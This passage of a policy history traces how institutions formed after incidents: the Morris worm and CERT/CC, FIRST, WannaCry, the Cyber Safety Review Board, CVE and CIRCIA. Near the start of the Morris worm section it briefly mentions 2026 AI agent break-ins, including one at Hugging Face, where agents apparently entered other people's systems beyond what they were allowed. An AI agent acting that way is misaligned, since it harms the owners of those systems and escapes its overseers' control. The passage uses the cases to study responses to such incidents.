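Theoptionspace attributes the speed of the 1986 response to a combination of fallout that plainly harmed many countries, an agency able to draft treaties, and a Soviet leadership that was becoming more open and was under heavy pressure from abroad. In 2011 most of the harm fell on Japan, and other governments could tell themselves that few of their own plants stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis. The IAEA existed both times, so its existence cannot explain the difference, and neither can the severity rating.

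Another reason is probably that the easy agreements already existed. After Chernobyl, governments filled an embarrassing gap by promising to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents. With that promise already in place by 2011, any substantial new treaty would have had to set binding safety standards for each country's reactors or let outsiders enforce them. Those measures would have cost money and limited national sovereignty, and governments had avoided them even in 1986, when fallout was landing on their own fields.

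## 1988: the Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the Internet until many of the computers it reached could do no other work. Within five weeks, the US Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It was the first incident response team, a group that receives reports of computer security incidents, coordinates the repair and warns others. Of the older cases, this one most resembles the AI agent break-ins of 2026, because in both a program got into other people's computers, did more than its maker had expected and left almost no lasting damage.

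### What the worm did

Robert Tappan Morris was 23. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) describes him as a talented computer scientist and known prankster who had graduated from Harvard that June and started at Cornell in August. He hacked into a computer at MIT and released the program from there to hide its origin.

The Internet was then a research network linking more than 500 smaller networks and about 60,000 computers, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). Five federal agencies ran its research networks, but no one managed the Internet as a whole, and each university or laboratory handled its own security.

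Morris's program was a worm, which spreads without anyone having to open or run it, although officials at the time mostly called it a virus. It entered computers through flaws in two common programs, one that delivered mail and one that gave out information about a computer's users. It also guessed weak passwords and exploited local networks whose computers trusted each other's users. The flaw in the mail program was a testing feature the developer had left on. Mark Eichin of MIT wrote that several people had reported the flaw to the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed the software, and that Berkeley's next release still contained it.

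Morris had tried to stop the worm from repeatedly infecting the same computer, but that part of the program did not work properly. Copies accumulated and made the machines extremely slow. This flaw made the worm spread much faster than he expected and also led people to notice it. The worm deleted no files and stole no data. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them.

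### How many computers it reached

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10 percent of the Internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay comparing the worm with the break-in at Hugging Face, still gives both numbers.

Press estimates that the worm infected 6,000 computers seem to go back to a television interview. On the Thursday night, a Boston camera crew visited the MIT staff fighting the worm and heard an estimate that it had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 computers. The MIT team, whose account appears in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of an official meeting held the following week, later called this "a pure guess". The press then reportedly applied MIT's 10 percent to all 60,000 computers on the Internet. But the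 worm could infect only two makes of computer running certain versions of the Unix operating system, and some sites had many more of these than others.

A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the Internet estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers, which would be 2 to 5 percent of those on the Internet. *A Tour of the Worm*, an early technical account by Seeley, gives only "hundreds or thousands". No official count exists, partly because no one was responsible for making one.

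Estimates of the cost vary even more. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. Two large government sites, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), an article in a security trade magazine, gave $96 million. A Cornell commission dismissed that estimate as grossly exaggerated and self-serving, according to *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989), a notice sent to a Unix mailing list.

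The lower figures are more believable, and they make the case more interesting because they suggest that a new institution came out of an event that may have affected one computer in fifty and cost less than an airliner.

### The improvised response

Berkeley detected the worm on Wednesday evening, and at 11:28 p.m. Eastern time a programmer in California sent the first warning. Berkeley posted a repair for the mail program early on Thursday. Groups at Berkeley and MIT worked through the night to disassemble the worm's code, and both had finished by Friday morning. Berkeley was lucky that experts on its version of Unix were in town for a workshop. Most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening.

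These people worked together because they already knew each other, directly or through someone else, and they called this the "old boy network". *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history of incident response, describes speakerphone meetings at which people wondered whether a repair was really another virus, or whether the caller was from MIT.

Laboratories outside that circle fared much worse. Los Alamos heard about the worm only on Thursday, after others had begun work on repairs, and most of what its staff then heard was inaccurate. They had no Unix expert who could tell a good repair from a bad one, and they did not receive the first repair until Thursday evening. The centre that monitored the military's part of the network could not detect the attack because the worm's traffic looked like ordinary use.

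Many sites protected themselves by switching off their mail or disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from the repairs. A warning posted from Harvard at 3:34 on Thursday morning took 26 hours to reach MIT. It would have been very useful, because it mentioned the second program flaw, which nobody fighting the worm had yet found. The MIT team thought only the worm's author could have known so much at that hour.

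The response to the worm had lacked organization, not technical skill. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military network, reported that users had not known whom to tell about the worm, that there was no plan for such an emergency, and that it was unclear who was responsible for protecting the networks.

### The meeting of 8 November

Six days after the worm's release, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), hosted a meeting of more than 75 people to work out what had gone wrong. The attendees came from the CIA, the FBI, the armed forces, the national laboratories and the universities that had done most of the work of responding to the worm.

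The attendees agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations. The first was a coordination centre that would take reports and distribute solutions at any hour, although its staff might be on call by beeper at night. The attendees also wanted a response team of specialists who could assemble quickly, and a bank of telephone lines with recorded instructions in case the network failed. They asked for a way to check that a repair was genuine, and for legal protection for anyone whose well-meant repair did damage. Other recommendations covered training, backups, evidence for the police and a single government contact for journalists, who had taken up too much time at almost every site.

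The fourth recommendation was to stay on good terms with the old boy network. The National Computer Security Center admitted that this network, not government staff, had stopped the worm, and that its members would help again only if the government had their "support and trust". Don Alvarez of MIT added that most system managers did not know any security professionals, so they could not have called one.

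None of the recommendations involved licences, inspections or penalties. Anyone carrying them out also had to work within a recent law that made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for the security of unclassified government systems and the NSA responsible for classified ones. The worm had revealed problems within both agencies' responsibilities.

On the same day, Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), sent their director another plan. DARPA had created the Internet's first network and still sponsored it. Their memo, *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* (Scherlis, 1988), proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Senior officers would give the team its authority, government staff would support it, and leading programmers from industry, government and universities would do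 the technical work. The programmers would serve limited terms, and selection would be competitive enough to make an appointment an honour. The team would also deal with rumours. In May 1988, a false report of a coming virus had caused a great deal of defensive work, and DARPA based many of its procedures during the real attack on that experience.

The memo also warned that any formal system had to be at least as efficient as the informal one that had just worked, which ruled out a centre that would make experts wait for permission.

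### Five weeks and four part-time workers

DARPA chose the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a research centre that the federal government already funded, to host CERT/CC. Slayton and Clarke report that the two organisations had only "a handshake agreement" when they wrote a charter and asked Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, to run CERT/CC.

| Date | Time since the worm | Event |
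|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1988 | 6 days | The official meeting recommends a coordination centre, and DARPA staff propose a national team |
| 14 November | 12 days | A Defense Department review team meets, and its report names the prototype at Carnegie Mellon as the model |
| Mid-November | about 2 weeks | DARPA establishes the team, by GAO's dating |
| 6 December | 34 days | The Defense Department announces CERT/CC, which gets its first call that night |
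| About 13 December | about 6 weeks | Four people are working on it part-time |
| June 1989 | 7 months | The centre has five people, with more than 100 specialists on call |

The written proposals for a centre date from six days after the worm's release. A more flattering account, which the Foundation for American Innovation traces to later testimony, has the team appearing within 72 hours. By that point, on the Saturday evening, most sites had been clear of the worm for only about a day, though someone at DARPA may already have decided that a centre was necessary. The announcement may also have reached people slowly, because one copy of the press release is dated 13 December.

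The first telephone call came 34 days after the worm. That is still much faster than the earlier cases. INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate, took nine months to start, and NASA's reporting system for pilots took more than sixteen months. CERT/CC could open so quickly because it was so small. Neither GAO's account of its origins nor Slayton and Clarke's gives a founding budget.

Some of the first staff knew nothing about computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, joined because he happened to work for Pethia. He answered the phone, wrote down each caller's problem and passed it to someone at the institute who might understand it. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, watched him for a while, said "hell, I can do that" and joined him. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Ken van Wyk,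 who ran a mailing list about computer viruses, brought more experience when he arrived in June 1989.

### How the centre worked without authority

DARPA (1988) announced a narrow remit for the team, which would serve research users of the Internet and act as a prototype for similar teams serving other groups of computer users. The National Computer Security Center and NIST were to lead in creating those teams. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) shows that the department expected them to build something larger, a national centre with staff on duty day and night, emergency communications and access to senior decision-makers. The prototype in Pittsburgh was meant to show how such a centre could work.

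CERT/CC could recommend that a university install a fix or that a manufacturer write one, but it had no power to order anyone to act. Its officials knew that people would listen only if they found the advice good. In a message from the centre to Unix users, DeHart (1989) described the centre's mission as supplementing the ways "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies. The centre kept a list of those experts and gave everyone else a phone number to call.

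Basing the centre at a university made this easier. Participants at the 8 November meeting had suggested a centre supported jointly by NIST and the NSA, but many academics would have hesitated to tell an intelligence agency about security holes in their computers. Carnegie Mellon, which hosted the centre, was one of the universities the worm had hit. The Defense Department still funded the centre, and the NSA's computer security staff still had a part in the plans, so the distance from government was partly a matter of appearance. It probably still mattered, because reporting to the centre was voluntary.

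Confidentiality served the same purpose. A site that reports a break-in admits that its defences failed, and may show other intruders where to try next. According to the DARPA memo, discussing such matters would take "a high level of trust and respect for privacy". CERT/CC kept the names of reporting sites confidential, much as NASA does for pilots, but it could not offer immunity in return. People who called the Pittsburgh centre got only technical help, and only if the staff could find someone who knew the answer. The centre was also building a relationship with the FBI, which could have made some callers nervous.

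DARPA funded CERT/CC, which expected to rely on that money for three to five years, until the Internet's users valued the service enough for other funding to replace it. No statute protected the centre, so a new DARPA director with different priorities could have ended it as informally as it was set up.

### What GAO found in 1989

On 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm, a House subcommittee chairman asked GAO for a review. The chairman and GAO later agreed to center it on the incident. GAO published the report in June 1989. It was the first GAO report available over the Internet, and GAO asked readers to send an email so that it could count them.

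GAO found that the Internet had no central point for dealing with security, that some sites had careless password habits and poorly trained managers, and that repairs for known flaws spread too slowly. Two break-ins soon after the worm illustrate the last problem. Berkeley had sent out a repair for a flaw in a file transfer program in October 1988. Mitre, a research organisation, installed it on many of its computers, but intruders got into one it had missed. Livermore installed the repair wherever it could, but intruders got into machines whose manufacturer had not yet issued one.

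One manufacturer told GAO that a single flaw could require about a dozen different repairs, that each had to be tested in case it opened a new hole, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not fixed the two flaws it had used. CERT/CC could tell people about this problem and ask a manufacturer to hurry, but it could not solve it.

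GAO supported the new response teams but thought someone also had to make policy for the whole Internet. It recommended that the president's science adviser form a group of the agencies that funded the network to provide "policy, direction, and coordination" on security. The White House science office did not intend to follow the advice and was waiting for a bill on a new national research network. GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

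### Cornell, the court and the argument over Morris

Cornell appointed a commission under its vice president for information technologies, Stuart Lynn. Morris declined to speak to it, so the members worked from his computer files, telephone records and technical reports. In April 1989 they concluded that he had acted alone and ignored the obvious consequences. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes their suggestion that the programme may have come from "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker".

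The commission also thought the profession was partly responsible, because Morris had worked among Unix programmers who had few clear rules about security or about reporting flaws. The Foundation for American Innovation reads the commission's report as close to a confession on the profession's behalf.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, the commission considered the worm neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal. Federal prosecutors did consider it a crime, but it was not clear that they could win. No federal law mentioned viruses or worms, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 did not define "access" or say whether merely slowing a computer counted as preventing its use. Two bills to cover such programs were before Congress in 1989, but prosecutors won a conviction without them. Morris became the first person convicted at trial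 under the 1986 act, according to Hack Curio's *An Event to Revere Not Fear*, and received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Some people thought Morris deserved thanks. Clifford Stoll, a Harvard astronomer who had helped fight the worm, asked on a slide at the November meeting whether "this guy" had done everyone a favour by exposing their weaknesses. Several experts told The Wall Street Journal that they would hire him. A Washington Post reader found it odd that manufacturers blamed Morris for holes in products they had sold.

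The Cornell commission rejected this defence. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, the university's statement, says that releasing the worm was not "an heroic event" because people already knew that Unix had many security flaws. Specialists did know, and Time had put computer viruses on its cover that autumn. But that knowledge had achieved little in the case of the mail flaw, which Berkeley had heard about and shipped again. The worm got the flaw fixed within hours. That does not justify releasing it, because Morris could have demonstrated the flaw on a few computers whose owners had agreed.

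### Why it led to a coordinating body

The 1937 elixir deaths led to a regulator that can keep a drug off the market, while the worm led to a telephone number to call in an emergency. The most obvious reason for the difference is the amount of harm. The elixir killed 105 people, while researchers lost a couple of days to the worm. The people it hurt were also the people who understood it best. They wanted help with the next emergency and didn't want officials to tell them how to run their computers. No large group of outsiders was demanding protection from them. Denning (1989), in a report for NASA, described a sharp public reaction, but the public demanded that users be more aware and accountable.

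The cause was also easy to divide into three parts. The courts could deal with Morris, and a coordination centre could reduce the kind of confusion seen over those two days. The third part, flawed software and slow repairs, was at least as important as the other two. A regulator might have set repair deadlines for manufacturers, but nobody with power over them sought that role. CERT/CC addressed the confusion well but could do little about the software.

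DARPA, the sponsor, probably had the most influence on CERT/CC's form. It funded research and had no role in regulation. It could pay for a small centre at an institute it already worked with, without asking Congress for a law. Creating a regulator would have required legislation, and Congress would first have had to choose between NIST, the NSA and the five agencies that ran the research networks. Similarly, after the Columbine shootings, lawmakers used the remedies already within their power.

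The FDA's supporters had spent years drafting a bill on drugs, but no one had done the same for Internet security. DARPA did have a recent hoax to learn from, an institute with staff to spare and, within a week, a recommendation endorsed by everyone at the official meeting.

These reasons are hard to separate with a single case, since all of them pointed the same way. GAO's failed recommendation helps a little in separating them. The group it proposed would have had no power to punish anyone and would have addressed a gap that the worm had exposed only months earlier, but the recommendation failed because the one office GAO had picked to create the group did not want to. The coordination centre, by contrast, had a sponsor willing to pay for it in November 1988, before anyone had settled who was in charge of the Internet.

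## 1989 to 2026: how computer incident response grew and what was dismantled

DARPA set up CERT/CC after the Morris worm and meant it to be a prototype for other teams. In the summer of 1989, CERT/CC and NIST held the first of several workshops for people who wanted to run such teams. Seventy-nine people registered, from research organisations, the armed forces, intelligence and police agencies, and companies such as IBM and AT&T. The Department of Energy, NASA and the military soon had teams of their own.

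Even with more teams, responders struggled to coordinate in the next emergency. In October 1989, a worm called WANK, short for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected computers around the world on DECnet, a different kind of network from the Internet. Computer scientists at several sites analysed it independently. According to Slayton and Clarke, the scientists made small errors that kept them from realising they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later said they could have moved faster if they could have shared information "among trusted individuals".

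### From 11 teams to more than 700

In 1990, CERT/CC and ten other teams founded a "CERT System" to coordinate their work. Nine of the eleven belonged to the US government. The name seemed to put CERT/CC, which was based in Pittsburgh, at the centre, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST traces its founding to the WANK worm and the trouble teams had working across languages, time zones and conventions.

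FIRST is an association and cannot give its members orders. It offers them contacts in other organisations and countries, an annual conference, and smaller closed meetings where people can speak more freely. Under its early rules, a new team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee to join. The team also had to say whom it served, how to reach it and how it protected its messages.

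CERT/CC staff helped foreign teams get started because intruders abroad were attacking American networks. In 1992, hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities stood to lose research money if they could not stop the attacks. They asked the Australian government to pay for a response team. When it refused, they started one anyway in March 1993, with very little money. That team became AusCERT, which served the whole country.

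The membership figures for the 1990s come from Slayton and Clarke. The others come from *FIRST*, a CERT/CC presentation by Houle (2007), and from FIRST's publications, including the FIRST (2018) slides. The latest figure is on FIRST's home page, which gives no date for it.

| Date | Members | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 11 | Ten in the United States, one French |
| March 1993 | 21 | 16 in the United States, five in Europe |
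| September 1996 | 59 | 42 in the United States, 13 in Europe, four elsewhere |
| June 2007 | 188 | 41 countries |
| 2018 | 387 | 83 countries |
| Latest count | More than 700 | Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania |

Membership spread to new regions more slowly than the totals suggest. Japan and Korea joined only in 1998, the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African ones in 2010. The mix of members also changed, and by 1996 companies made up 39 percent of the membership, more than civilian government or universities.

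### Why trust was harder than technology

Slayton and Clarke studied the field's history from 1989 to 2005, using archives and interviews with seventeen of its early leaders. They found that the hardest problem was getting strangers to trust each other. News of an unrepaired flaw helps an attacker as much as a defender, so a team that shares it has to trust the recipient to keep it quiet, and the recipient has to trust that the repair is genuine. The people who stopped the Morris worm had this trust because they knew each other, but a response team in Pittsburgh could not know everyone at several hundred other teams. Some of the newcomers were also competitors, or had promised their customers confidentiality. In 1997, a FIRST task force warned that maintaining trust would be "a major challenge".

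Responders first tried to solve this with written standards. In 1994, forty-one of them met at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes the Internet's technical standards. The working group that came out of the meeting published RFC 2350 in June 1998, which lists what a response team should tell the public: whom it serves, which organisation it belongs to, what authority it has, which incidents it handles and how to send it a secure message. A handbook for new teams followed in December.

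The standard described a good team, but a careless team could publish the same description. The Melissa virus, which spread worldwide in March 1999, showed how much was still missing. CERT/CC took calls from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand. FIRST asked its members how badly the virus had hit them, and took almost four days to compile a global summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German academic network's team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

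Europe had meanwhile tried a central body, EuroCERT, to pass reports between national teams. The association of European research networks paid for it from 1997. Some teams thought it was too "top-down" and competed with their own work, and they never agreed on what it should do. It closed in September 1999, when its funding was about to end and its main operator had taken a job at Cisco.

A more modest service, Trusted Introducer, replaced it a year later. It keeps a list of teams it knows to be real and, for a fee, accredits teams after checking that they follow good practice. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic team, designed the service, and their companies still ran it in 2020. Teams in the Asia-Pacific region founded their own association, APCERT, in 2003. Its steering committee accredits members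 for free, partly because wealth varies so much across the region. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams took part in a joint drill in 2004, when Chinese and Korean hackers often attacked Japanese networks over wartime grievances.

Some of the best evidence for Slayton and Clarke's argument comes from after the standards existed. A European training course lasted two days because employers would not pay for three, but participants asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night. Responders also designed a common format so that computers could exchange incident reports automatically. The format, which Stikvoort mocked for having so many options, worked only between teams that had already agreed in detail how to fill it in.

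Technology did replace some personal trust. Encryption let teams that had never met verify each other's messages, and security advisories reached responders on every continent. The interviewees may also overrate these friendships because they spent their careers building them. But EuroCERT had money, a host and a sensible purpose, and it still failed when the teams it was meant to serve did not want it. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that a response network for AI agent incidents would need years of similar work, which should start now.

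### The move into government

CERT/CC in Pittsburgh was the closest thing the United States had to a national response team until 2003, when the new Department of Homeland Security set up US-CERT and ran it with CERT/CC. In 2018, Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the department, and US-CERT became part of it. CISA warns about attacks, helps organisations recover from them and coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

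CERT/CC is still at Carnegie Mellon, 38 years after its first call, but it is no longer the national contact for computer emergencies. Its main public work is now on software flaws, whose slow repair was the problem it was least able to solve in 1989. When someone finds a flaw that affects several manufacturers, CERT/CC can contact them, help them agree on when to disclose it, and publish a notice.

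A statute protects CISA but has not kept it fully staffed. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described an agency still trying to rebuild in September. In November, *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) noted that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 and that the president's latest nominee faced Senate opposition that looked strong enough to block confirmation. The White House's National Cyber Director post was also vacant.

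The losses go beyond one agency. CSC 2.0 (2026), the successor to a commission Congress set up on cyber defence, tracks how many of the commission's recommendations the government has carried out. It found that nearly a quarter of those it had counted as fully implemented no longer were, the first substantial reversal since tracking began.

### WannaCry and reform in one country

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry exploited a known flaw to encrypt the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and demanded payment to unlock them. In Britain it reached more than a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service, which cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. Chatham House puts the cost at £92 million for the health service and about $8 billion worldwide. Some trusts shut down their own systems because no central advice had reached them in time,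 much as universities had disconnected themselves in 1988. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying an Internet domain name.

Britain already had a body that could take charge, the National Cyber Security Centre. It was new, but it had absorbed two existing teams, GovCert and CERT-UK, as Murdoch notes in *Transforming cyber incident response*. After the attack, the government centralised its response to cyber crises and brought cyber risks into the work of its central emergency unit.

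Nothing comparable happened between governments, although WannaCry had crossed more borders than the fallout from Chernobyl. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of an international institution with jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. FIRST had hundreds of members by then, but they were response teams, and it had no authority to negotiate for states. The informal response had also worked fairly well. Companies and officials shared what they knew, and the worst was over within a day, so governments had little reason to accept new obligations to each other. Chernobyl had created an obvious need for a promise of early warning, but WannaCry did not, because victims in every country found out at about the same time.

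### A review board without members

In December 2020, the United States learned that Russian intruders had entered government networks through an update to software made by the company SolarWinds. President Joe Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that created the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was to examine major incidents and publish the lessons, roughly as the NTSB does for air crashes. Its first members, from government agencies and private companies, took their seats in February 2022, about fourteen months after the discovery.

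The board completed three reviews, none of them about SolarWinds:

- Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used piece of software. The board recommended better reporting and monitoring.
- Lapsus$, a group of hackers who broke into large companies with simple tricks. The board recommended login methods that are harder to fool and stronger security at phone companies.
- The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of messages from senior US officials' accounts.

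The Microsoft report, published in spring 2024, had the clearest effect. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the board with that change. Jeff Greene led the team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, so he has reasons to think well of it, but he is frank about its design.

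He regrets the board's closeness to CISA more than any other mistake. The board sent its recommendations through CISA's director, and companies came to see it as controlled by CISA. In late 2024 it was starting a fourth review, of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone networks. The victims worried that whatever they told CISA while asking for help would reach the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the intelligence agencies than to CISA. Pilots had avoided the FAA's reporting programme in 1975 for much the same reason, until NASA began receiving the reports instead.

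The board also had no power to demand evidence or choose its own cases. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident.

In January 2025, during President Trump's first week back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory boards, saying it wanted to cut costs. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) lists an AI Safety and Security Board among those affected. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lost its members, leaving its review of Salt Typhoon unfinished. In May, four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the review board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). Some Republicans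 wanted changes to the board before it was restored. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that nothing prevented conflicts of interest, a fair concern about a board that drew members from the industry it reviewed.

The executive order is still in force, but the board had no members in November 2026. That month, Microsoft's email service, the FAA's air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase and a classified NSA network all failed within six days. Officials said none of the failures was an attack. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account covering all four. The old board might not have done so either, since it had never reviewed an accident. Bills to create a successor were in committee, and lawmakers will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

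### The list that nearly lost its contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Manufacturers, response teams and security products all identify flaws by these numbers, which prevents the kind of confusion that slowed the response to the WANK worm.

The research organisation Mitre runs the programme under a contract with CISA. In April 2025, Mitre warned that the contract would expire the next day and that the service might be interrupted. After security professionals protested, CISA extended the contract at the last moment for eleven months, and the list kept running. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the "contracting fiasco" led to a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that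 rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data as the number of flaws surged. Sceptical experts told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that CISA had not addressed how the records identify software or released the baseline figures that would show whether quality was improving. The programme survived the scare and is heavily used, but its legal position was still unsettled when CISA published the plan.

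### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Most American companies can choose whether to tell CISA about a break-in. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to change that. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to SolarWinds and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine adding urgency. Organisations covered by the law will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

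The duty cannot begin until CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security then delayed it further. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

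Many companies asked for a narrower rule. The main disputes are over which incidents and organisations it should cover, what records those organisations must keep and how to avoid reporting the same event to several regulators. Some of these objections are reasonable, because a company responding to an attack has little time to fill in similar forms for different regulators. But the delay also gives opponents more chances to weaken the rule, as Birkland's account of policy windows would predict. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's note to clients, suggested in October that they request meetings with the White House about the remaining burdens. More than four years after Congress acted, the law had not yet required any company to report.

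### Survivors and casualties

| Body or measure | Legal basis | Host | Funding | Daily use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Agreements and contracts | A university institute | Mostly federal | Coordinates repairs of software flaws | Working |
| FIRST | Voluntary association | Its members | Fees and sponsors | Contacts and shared information | More than 700 members |
| CISA | Statute | Homeland Security | Congress | Warnings and help with attacks | Working, without a confirmed director |
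| CVE list | Federal contract | Mitre | CISA | A common name for each flaw | Working, legal role unsettled |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | None between reviews | No members |
| CIRCIA reporting duty | Statute | CISA | Congress | None until the rule takes effect | Rule under review |

A strong legal basis does not explain the pattern very well. FIRST and CERT/CC have lasted more than three decades without a statute of their own, while CIRCIA is a statute and has produced no reports. The review board does fit Lewis's findings, since it was created by executive order and lost its members as soon as the other party took the White House.

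Daily usefulness better explains why the CVE list kept its funding and the board was dismissed. If the list had stopped, people in thousands of organisations would have noticed within days, and the threat of that was enough to make CISA find the money. The board's dismissal interrupted almost nobody's work. Its investigations might have made everyone a little safer in future, but they embarrassed the companies being investigated. Patashnik's research suggests that reforms are most fragile when they help many people slightly and hurt a few directly.

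FIRST also has many paying members, and hosts in many countries, so no single government can close it. The CVE list, though popular, nearly stopped because it depended on one contract.

However, the bodies that lasted also ask very little of companies. CERT/CC and FIRST offer help, and a company that dislikes their advice can ignore it. By contrast, the board published unwelcome findings, and CIRCIA will make companies disclose things they might prefer to keep quiet. It is therefore hard to tell how much CERT/CC and FIRST lasted because they were useful, and how much because companies had little reason to oppose them. CERT/CC probably could not have written the Microsoft report without losing the manufacturers' cooperation.

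Greene's proposals would strengthen an investigative board while preserving its purpose. He would move its staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and give the board limited power to compel evidence. He would also give the staff regular work between investigations. The NTSB's employees spend that time checking whether anyone has followed their recommendations, studying accident trends and providing safety training.

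## 2001 to 2026: the charge of overreaction after September 11, Enron and the 2008 crisis

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, a standard example of panicked lawmaking, is still in force, and ministers broadened it in 2023. Critics have also accused lawmakers of overreacting to September 11, the Enron fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. Judging those accusations requires an account of how overreactions happen and evidence to distinguish them from reforms that people merely dislike.

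### How a fear spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. An availability cascade usually begins when a vivid event puts a claim into public discussion. Each repetition makes the claim easier to recall and therefore more plausible, so more people repeat it.

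People join a cascade for two reasons. Those who know little about a risk may reasonably treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and those who have doubts may hide them to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Unlike Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who promote a solution, they promote a perception of the problem.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. But local newspapers printed frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organised protests and appeared on national television. In August 1978 the state health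 commissioner declared an emergency, and the state agreed to move 239 families.

In early 1980, someone leaked a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents before the EPA's reviewers had checked it. Other scientists later rejected the study as flawed. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. An expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect, and people who doubted the danger were accused of joining a cover-up. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion for five years. In 1982, an EPA study of 6,000 samples found no evidence of contamination. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund.

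This explains well how the fear grew, but it does not prove that the law was a mistake. The EPA had been drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity began, and Superfund covers sites across the country, so evidence from one neighbourhood cannot settle its value. Follow-up research published in 2011 also found that more children than expected were born prematurely at Love Canal before the evacuation. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to long-ignored problems.

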